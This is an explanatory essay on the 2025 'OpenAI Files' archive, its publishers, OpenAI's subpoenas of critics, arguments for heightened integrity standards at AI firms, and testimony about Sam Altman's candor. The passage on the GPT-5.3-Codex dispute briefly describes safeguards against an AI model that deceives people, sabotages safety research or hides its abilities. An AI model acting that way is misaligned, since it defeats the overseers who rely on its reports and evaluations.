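# The OpenAI Files (2025) and the case for exceptional integrity standards at AI companies

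## What the OpenAI Files are, who made them and how they were received

The OpenAI Files is an online archive of evidence about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Two American watchdog nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025. They gathered criticism of the company's governance, its leaders' conduct and its handling of safety. They use this material to argue that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work that people do, must meet exceptionally high standards of integrity.

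The archive is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The front page of *The OpenAI Files* (2025) lists four areas of concern: restructuring, CEO integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway a decision made on behalf of others. The charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and of CEO Sam Altman's investments are the authors' best guesses. A section titled "A Vision for Change" proposes reforms.

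Much of this makes sense only in light of OpenAI's unusual legal structure at the time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited investors' returns and sent any excess to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. Nolan (2025) explained in Fortune, in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, that the board answered only to the mission. The subsidiary also had a duty to the mission, and *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* treats whether that duty survives as the key question in the dispute. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In May 2025 it dropped its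 plan to make that company independent of the nonprofit. The revised plan was still waiting on the attorneys general of California and Delaware when the Files came out.

### The two groups and their money

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024 and was still its only employee when Field (2025) wrote about the group in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, published by The Verge in October 2025. Johnston had previously worked at the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two animal-advocacy and food nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* covers how watchdog tactics from animal rights were carried over to AI. The Midas Project says on its website that it checks whether a company follows its own policies, publishes the gaps, and rallies employees, customers and allied groups until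 the company acts.

The Tech Oversight Project has a broader focus. Its *About Us* page lists its tools as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics", and its usual targets as Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, has a background in Democratic politics. Both publishers are open about being campaign groups.

*The OpenAI Files* states that it was produced with complete editorial independence and without money, direction or help from any OpenAI competitor. It specifically rules out Elon Musk, his company xAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but these denials do not show who does fund the project.

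The best evidence on the Midas Project's funding is what Johnston told prospective donors in late 2024 on the group's page at the funding site Manifund. The group had started on less than $25,000 and by then had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. The money came mainly from individuals. The largest institutional grant, $31,000, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (unrelated to the San Francisco Foundation, discussed below). Johnston also wrote that some institutions found the work too adversarial to support. The group's policy, according to its donation page, *The Midas Project*, is to accept no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and none from their leaders.

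The one institutional grant is a little awkward because the money may have come from an investor in an OpenAI competitor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which evaluators recommended grants to a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, whom Anthropic named as lead investor when it announced its first big funding round in 2021. If Tallinn also funded the earlier $31,000 grant, he supplied a good part of the Midas Project's early budget. This would not make the authors' statement false, since it covers only support for the Files from competitors themselves, and the sum is small. But the archive devotes a whole heading to indirect financial ties, so its readers would probably want to know about this one.

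Tech Oversight says it is supported by "everyday people" and names no funder on the same page. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, lists a $150,000 grant to the group, approved in December 2023. InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, lists another funder, the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, led by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes. Neither funder competes with OpenAI.

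### What the archive rests on

The Tech Oversight Project counted over 200 sources, "including testimonies from dozens of ex-employees", in its launch press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The front page instead mentions dozens of *reports* from former employees, and one person can be behind several reports. The sources are mostly lawsuits, corporate disclosures, open letters, press articles and social media posts, and Nolan noted that news outlets had already carried much of the content. According to Field, the source material also included confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, which outsiders cannot check.

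Compiling material that is already public has some value. The front page sets OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns beside its December 2024 plan for a company that balances shareholders' interests against other interests. Both texts are OpenAI's own, so the comparison doesn't rely on witnesses, and readers can see in a minute what might otherwise take an afternoon to find. A compilation can also show that several people who left at different times made the same complaint, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint from one unhappy ex-employee.

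That second benefit depends on the complaints being independent of each other, which a count of sources doesn't reliably show. The front page quotes Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, who both reportedly doubted that Altman should lead the company to AGI. Both quotations cite the same Atlantic article from May 2025, which Nolan attributes to the journalist Karen Hao. Nolan also relays criticism of Altman by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, and that comes from Hao's book. So the words of four senior people reached the public through one reporter. Hao may well have reported them all correctly, but a mistake in Hao's reporting could affect all four, and later articles that repeat the quotations add no further evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, is a more independent source because he posted his complaint about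 the company's safety culture on X under his own name.

The OpenAI Files is also selective, because its purpose was to collect "documented concerns". It may be a good guide to which promises OpenAI's critics think the company broke, but it doesn't show how many the company kept.

The two publishers described the project somewhat differently. Johnston told The Verge that it was archival and that readers should "draw their own conclusions", while Haworth gave her own conclusions in the press release, accusing Altman of having repeatedly lied to board members and engaged in self-dealing. OpenAI declined to comment when The Verge asked about the Files.

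### Launch week and the second-hand versions

The Verge and TechCrunch covered the launch, and Fortune followed on 20 June. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune either, so in that first week the company neither conceded nor answered the individual charges. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) wrongly described the site as a compilation of "internal documents", which makes it sound like a leak.

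Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, had followed OpenAI closely for years and described the Files as a compilation more than a set of revelations. A few of the complaints about Altman were new even to Mowshowitz, but they did not much change his overall picture. He thought the main use was for people who had missed the earlier stories, or who wanted something to send to a friend who had. (Mowshowitz was also among the named evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.)

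Many readers will have come across the Files through a digest. The most widely shared was a list of findings that Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, posted on X, disclosing that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had selected them. Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) used ChatGPT for the same task. Such digests tend to blur the difference between kinds of evidence. Wiblin's numbered list mixes direct quotations and press reports with an item that is, on its face, a rumor. Anyone who wants to rely on an item should first find it in the Files, then check the source cited there.

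### The subpoenas

Two months later, OpenAI made its first known move toward Johnston, the archive's author, through a lawsuit in which he had no part. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, was suing to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, reported that the company's leaders seemed to suspect Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of backing its critics. OpenAI's lawyers began sending those critics subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence.

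On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston was traveling in California when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. OpenAI asked about any link to Musk. According to Field, it also asked for every funder's name, the amount and date of each gift, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure or any possible change to them.

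Taken literally, the last demand covered nearly everything the Midas Project had done on the subject, including the confidential conversations behind the Files. It also covered private details about people who had signed an open letter on the restructuring. The group had helped organize the letter, which more than 10,000 people signed. Johnston said OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

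At least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas. Field names the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. The Tech Oversight Project, which had also put its name to the archive, had not reported receiving one by October.

The dispute became public that month, when Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, described how a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X, and Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange at length in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for it. To explain the other subpoenas, he wrote that several organizations, "some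 of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about funding and coordination. He added that requests for "all" documents are standard opening language, which lawyers on each side then narrow.

Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Johnston added that the group had publicly rated Musk's AI company as far worse than OpenAI, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked him about Musk, he would have answered "man I wish".

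Kwon's point about timing is more plausible than it sounded. Nineteen months before October 2025 is March 2024, just after Musk filed his first suit against OpenAI at the end of February. But no public evidence shows that the timing was more than a coincidence. The Midas Project's first campaign targeted an AI coding startup rather than OpenAI, and Johnston told Field that the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so Musk, if he were the funder, would "have to be very thrifty about it".

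The breadth of the demands is harder to defend. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, accepted that the counterclaims entitled the company to some evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow. But Page pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in Musk's case. What they had in common with Encode was a public campaign against OpenAI's plans. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see the relevance, and noted that a small group would face heavy legal fees whether it complied or fought. In August, a judge who had earlier let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain that way.

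Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company, writing on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Achiam accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in AI regulation and agreed that Musk was "out to get us". But he objected that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

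Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to hand over everything, and as of October 2025 had avoided producing the full set of documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection. Kwon last said of Encode that discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. It is less clear how the demand on Johnston formally ended, and Landymore's later account gives no resolution. Johnston told Field that the demand "kind of made us uninsurable." When he tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the fight between OpenAI and Musk.

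The Midas Project continued its work regardless. In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) cited the group's research on an AI industry super PAC. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September the group alleged OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

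## The argument that AI leaders must meet an unusually high standard

Most of *The OpenAI Files* is evidence, and the evidence matters only if the people who run OpenAI owe the public more than other executives do. The authors make that case in a few sentences under the heading "A Vision for Change". In steps, it goes like this:

1. OpenAI itself believes that humanity may be only a few years from technology that could automate most human labor.
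2. Leaders should meet a higher standard of integrity the more is at stake in their work, and the fewer outside checks they face.
3. OpenAI falls short of that standard.
4. OpenAI's leadership and governance must therefore change.

The second premise is partly a reconstruction. In the passage Nolan quoted in Fortune, The OpenAI Files says that governance and leadership integrity "must reflect the magnitude and severity of the mission", which covers only the stakes. The part about checks comes from the report's complaint that the nonprofit's board would lose the authority it needs to hold the company to its mission. Including this part improves the argument, because a standard based only on the stakes would require leaders to be just as upright at a company under constant inspection as at one that nobody watched.

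The conclusion is milder than Haworth's accusations in the press release. *The OpenAI Files* says that OpenAI "could one day meet those standards", and the journalist Dmitriy Filonov's summary lists a new investigation of Altman among the report's proposals. Whether OpenAI falls short depends on evidence about particular people and decisions, but readers can test the first two premises without that evidence.

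### OpenAI's own forecast

The OpenAI Files takes OpenAI at its word about AGI and doesn't argue that the forecast is right. OpenAI can hardly object to this, but AI companies have a commercial reason to make such forecasts, since they attract investors. In the Tech Oversight Project's launch press release, Haworth herself referred to "the emerging world of overpromised artificial intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with a warning that AI may soon do most people's work.

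One version of the argument relies only on what OpenAI believes. It charges the company with inconsistency, because a company that expects to remake the economy should behave accordingly, even if its forecast turns out to be wrong. This gives OpenAI a reason to raise its own standards, but it gives a regulator much less reason to impose them. Regulation requires some real chance that the technology will arrive, though the chance needn't be large if the consequences would be. In the TechCrunch article *The 'OpenAI Files' Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, Rebecca Bellan also makes the public's claim depend on the forecast: if Altman is right, people deserve to understand who is building AGI and to have a say.

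Automating labor is also different from causing a disaster. If machines did most work, the obvious question would be who gets the money, which is why the Files discuss at length OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns, set at 100 times their stake. The claim that AI is dangerous needs separate evidence, and some has appeared since the Files were published. In February 2026, Altman said that a new coding model was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already released that model, so the case for high stakes no longer rests entirely on a prediction about AGI.

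### Harm, promises and legal duty

The OpenAI Files and its supporters give at least three reasons why OpenAI in particular should show unusual integrity, and these reasons apply to different companies.

The broadest reason for an unusually high standard is the size of the possible harm. Nisan Stiennon, a former employee quoted by Futurism, warned that "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed". A Change.org petition from May 2024, *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety*, used the phrase "unusually high standard" a year before the Files did, and applied it to "the people and corporations building AI". The Files likewise refer to "the companies leading the race to AGI". A standard based on this reason would apply equally to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and every other frontier developer, whatever their histories.

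However, the dangers of AI don't by themselves show what kind of safeguard to use. In July 2025, an advisory board convened by OpenAI called the technology "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). The board called for continued nonprofit control, which is a structural safeguard.

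OpenAI's promises would matter even if its technology were harmless. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes the company's restructuring, quotes Altman as saying in 2017, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". When OpenAI promised in 2019 to put its mission first, it said it was committed "legally and personally", so the pledge was about people as well as corporate form. Such pledges may have led researchers to take jobs there and officials to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

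The argument that a company's promises raise the standard it must meet applies mainly to OpenAI. A rival that made no promises would face a lower standard, so companies might learn to promise less. The reply is presumably that such a rival also never gained the trust that the promises won. Still, it would be a bad result if the safest policy for an AI company were to have no stated principles.

Among the leading developers, only OpenAI developed under a charity whose directors have a legal duty to its mission. A charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, and attorneys general enforce it, while members of the public generally can't sue. Johnston therefore overstated the law in the launch press release by saying that OpenAI's structure creates "a fiduciary duty to humanity" (a fiduciary must put someone else's interests first) and calling it "a legal obligation to every reader of this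 report". OpenAI does have a charitable purpose, however. Not For Private Gain quotes its articles of incorporation, which contrast the mission with "the private gain of any person". How far the duty still reaches the company's managers depends on the restructuring agreements.

Distinguishing these reasons helps determine which demands apply to which companies. OpenAI's obligation to cap profits comes from its promises or the charity's purpose, so it would be strange to require a cap of Google because AI is dangerous. Every frontier developer has a duty to report dangerous test results honestly, because that duty comes from the danger itself.

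### Integrity, competence and candor

Integrity, in this argument, means being honest, keeping one's word and not letting personal interest decide matters others depend on, and it is separate from competence. The Files criticize rushed safety evaluations, which could reflect a failure of either. Managers might have misjudged how long the tests would take, or they might have known the time was too short and told people otherwise. A company can make up for a leader's weak technical judgment by hiring good engineers. A dishonest leader is harder to work around because the engineers, the board and the auditors all depend on what the leader tells them.

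Candor means not lying to the people one answers to, and telling them what they need to know without being asked. This is different from publishing documents. A company could publish a long safety report with every model while its chief executive withheld information the board needed. It could also be candid without publishing. For example, California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and a California Assembly analysis describes those summaries as confidential.

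Suppose one company has an evasive chief executive, but outside auditors can test every model and stop a release. Another has a candid chief executive and no outside checks. The audited company seems safer. Its auditors can test the models whatever the chief executive tells them, and they will remain when that executive leaves. The candid chief executive may be sincerely wrong, with no outside auditor to catch the mistake. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that the executive was candid, since a good liar would look much the same.

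But real audits can't yet do what these imaginary ones do. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can operate independently for long periods, so it relies on stand-in tests. An auditor with the same tests has to ask the staff what they have seen, and at that point an evasive leader matters a great deal. Johnston made a similar argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast, calling for transparency while technical solutions to safety remain elusive. The second premise survives the hard case, with the emphasis on its second half: the better the checks, the less anyone has to rely on a leader's character.

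### What the law asks of nuclear operators and public officials

Comparing AI leaders with people in other fields, such as nuclear operators and public officials, is one way to test that premise. The front page of *The OpenAI Files* mentions neither group, so any weakness in the comparison is not a weakness in its argument.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors, imposes a legal duty of candor on its licensees. Section 50.9 of its rules, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires the information they give the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". They must also report, within two working days, any information they have identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. The reporting rule covers only information the licensee has itself identified as significant, so a manager who avoids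 thinking about a worrying result may evade it.

Section 50.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct* (1998), forbids a licensee's employees and contractors to submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the regulator. The rule applies to individuals, including chief executives as well as technicians.

Section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, comes closest to a test of character. It requires operators to have "high assurance" that people are "trustworthy and reliable" if they can enter protected areas unescorted, can affect the plant's safety electronically, work in security, or run the vetting. Operators check each person's employment, credit and criminal records, and ask people outside the family about the person's reputation. Each person also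 undergoes a psychological assessment, and colleagues must report worrying behavior later on. The rule doesn't cover chief executives as such. It is aimed mainly at potential saboteurs, and bosses who hide safety problems fall under the rules on accurate information.

The details of the NRC's security and fitness-for-duty requirements may change. In June 2026 the agency proposed revising them in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). An NRC news release described the aim as replacing prescriptive rules with a performance-based framework.

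Federal officials face a different sort of rule, meant to address divided loyalty. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, executive-branch employees may not take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count too. Prosecutors don't have to show that the money changed the decision. An official can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or sometimes obtain a waiver. The president and vice president are exempt. Senior officials must also file public financial disclosure reports, whereas The OpenAI Files had to rely on guesses about Altman's investments.

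These rules support the idea that duties should grow with the stakes and with the power someone holds on others' behalf. They offer less support for a search for exceptional people, because they mostly require particular acts from ordinary people and penalize those who don't comply.

### What binds AI developers

The nearest equivalent for AI is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Its most relevant section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and large ones may not mislead the public about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

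This law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties for OpenAI and its large competitors. It requires less candor than the nuclear rule. Developers must file certain reports, including on critical safety incidents, but the ban on misleading statements doesn't require them to volunteer everything significant they learn. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban might encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

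The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. That limit applies to each violation (PolicyRisk, *SB 53*), and only the attorney general can sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about their required safety documents. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

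Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to vet the personal fitness of an AI company's head, the way a nuclear operator vets a technician's. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their frameworks, but it sets no conditions on who may run the company. General business law comes a little closer, since a court can bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. But that requires a proven securities fraud violation, and the rule isn't specific to AI.

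The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that Altman had rated "high" for cybersecurity. Within days of its release on 5 February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company rates and handles risks. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project interpreted a "high" rating as requiring safeguards against a model that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities, and OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

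OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had found no such ability in this model, based on stand-in tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The company had explained this reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model. Calvin, of Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

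OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This description shows how much depended on a term that nobody could measure well. It doesn't prove the Midas Project's case, because a model can work for hours while a person steers it, and the system card also mentions such steering.

The good-faith exception may not protect OpenAI, even if the company's reading was honest. The exception covers statements about compliance, but the law's penalty section makes a developer's failure to follow its own framework a separate violation (California, 2025). OpenAI could have easily avoided this argument, since the law allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low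 the floor SB 53 sets is".

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as of December 2026 there was no public finding for either side. The allegation remains disputed. Even a finding against OpenAI would show only that the company hadn't followed a document, which could happen under honest leaders.

### Objections

Leaders' character matters even when there is oversight, because leaders can outlast the institutions meant to restrain them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back after a chaotic week and a staff revolt. Whoever was right about the dismissal, the board's decision didn't last. Someone could still argue that reform should focus on oversight, which shouldn't depend on finding good people. Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor quoted in Fortune (2026), sees OpenAI's makeover as "a test case for how we, as a society,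 oversee" organizations that could do great good or catastrophic harm. The OpenAI Files covers oversight as well as character, and "responsible governance" is the first of its three areas of reform.

The choice of OpenAI as the target is easier to criticize. AI News' *'OpenAI Files' Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI*, an article written with help from ChatGPT, asks why Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta shouldn't get the same scrutiny. They should, as far as the reason for scrutiny is danger. The Midas Project says that it monitors leading AI companies generally, and OpenAI's promises and charitable origins are decent reasons to start with it. OpenAI can also fall short of a standard whether or not others do. But the archive can't show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. The article says that comparable internal criticism hasn't emerged as clearly from DeepMind or Anthropic, but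 that could mean that those companies are better run or that their staff talk less.

The campaigners, former employees and competitors who judge AI leaders have motives of their own. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) complained that many of its most powerful detractors, Musk included, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". That is a good reason to be careful with Musk's claims, but it doesn't change the contents of a signed document. Much of what matters about integrity can also be reduced to narrower questions that an outsider can answer, such as whether an executive disclosed an investment before voting on a deal. Section 208 takes this approach and doesn't require anyone to decide whether an official is a good person.

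Some regulators judge people directly. In Britain, regulators must approve senior bank managers as "fit and proper", a test that assesses honesty and integrity separately from competence. A similar power over AI companies would carry a risk, because a government could use it against executives it disliked.

The most practical difficulty is that if OpenAI alone slows down to satisfy its critics, a less careful company may get ahead. OpenAI's own policy reflects a version of this worry. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Rules that bind every large developer are the natural answer, though a state law does little about competitors it doesn't cover.

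The difficulty is more serious for some standards than for others. Keeping the profit cap could have been expensive, since $6.6 billion of OpenAI's 2024 funding would have turned into debt unless the company restructured. Long safety tests cause delays. But a chief executive who tells the board the truth and stays out of decisions that affect his own investments gives a rival almost no advantage.

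## The charges about candor, conflicts of interest and secrecy, and how they have held up

The best-known charge in *The OpenAI Files* is that Altman did not tell the board the truth. OpenAI's directors made that charge first, when they dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Their announcement, reprinted by Fortune (2023), gave no examples. This probably hurt the directors, because staff had only their word to go on. More than 700 employees joined the campaign to bring Altman back, according to Techzine, and he returned in less than five days. Two of the directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Fortune (2023) reported that Adam D'Angelo was the only previous director on the new initial board of three, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and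 Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony

The OpenAI Files quotes Sutskever and Murati only through one journalist, Karen Hao. Both have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, so the charge no longer depends on her reporting.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

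Sutskever had seen little of the conduct described in the memo firsthand. Most of the screenshots, possibly all, came from Murati. The memo claimed that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap about it or speak to Jason Kwon, whose views on a safety review took up a whole section of the memo. He said of the people he could have asked, "It didn't occur to me."

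Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of at least one episode, testifying that Altman had told him and a colleague "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he saw that as lying, but his own lawyer objected and he never answered. He also called the board's process rushed, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review episode, he said no.

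Sutskever and Murati are not fully independent witnesses. Where his memo relied on her, the charge depends on her evidence, which is more direct. In video testimony played in court in May 2026, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported her most specific accusation, that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. The board was the internal body that reviewed models before release. This appears to be the episode in Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had eventually gone through the review.

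If Murati is right, this is the most serious charge in the dispute, because the false statement was about a safety check. But it is still one person's sworn account of a conversation.

Toner gave broader testimony, telling the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and describing a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reported Altman's answer, which its headline quotes. When Musk's lawyer asked him in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he attributed the board's complaints to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying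 to deceive the board." He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

A month before that testimony, The New Yorker published Farrow and Marantz's long investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). The reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. Altman gave them numerous interviews, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) noted to his credit. They described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). They found no single decisive piece of evidence. Amodei's material may be the most useful part, because he left OpenAI in 2020 and his complaints can't have come from Murati's 2023 screenshots.

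### The Startup Fund and the law firm's review

The Files also charge that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and didn't tell the board for years. Toner made this complaint publicly in May 2024. Nobody disputes that he owned the fund. OpenAI said that putting it in Altman's name was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up control in 2024.

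That defense addresses profiteering, but the charge is that the chief executive kept what he owned from the board. A board needs to know this to judge whether he is independent, even if he earns nothing from what he owns. The evidence for the charge is mainly the former directors' word, though they are well placed to know what they hadn't been told.

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (Deliso, 2024) reported that the board announced the outcome in March 2024 and expressed "full confidence" in his leadership. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the company's finances. The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

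A board can lose trust in someone for good reasons, and conduct that doesn't require dismissal may still be dishonest. OpenAI never released a written report that would show what the lawyers thought about this. Six people involved told The New Yorker that the review seemed designed to limit transparency, and Techzine's summary of the article says the review ended without clear findings on integrity. The Files claim that the reviewers found "many instances" of Altman "saying different things to different people". If so, the public summary left out the finding that mattered most to the old board.

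Sutskever's account offers mild support for the review. He confirmed that the lawyers had interviewed him and said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it. But he felt too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the nine jurors took under two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. He had claimed that OpenAI and its founders breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

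The jury never reached the merits, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether Altman had been honest. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled that question, because a jury could decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust without deciding what Altman told his directors in 2023. If the finding bears on secrecy at all, it slightly favors OpenAI, since courts often allow more time to sue to plaintiffs who had no way of knowing what was going on.

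### How far to trust the witnesses

Several of Altman's accusers now run rival companies. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, Amodei heads Anthropic, and Murati, as Futurism noted, leads Thinking Machines Lab. Musk has his own AI business and was asking the court to remove Altman. These interests are a reason to treat what they say now with care, but a weaker reason to discount what Sutskever wrote in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member.

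Sutskever also had little to gain financially by telling a court that OpenAI's chief executive lied. He testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* describes him as one of the company's largest known individual shareholders.

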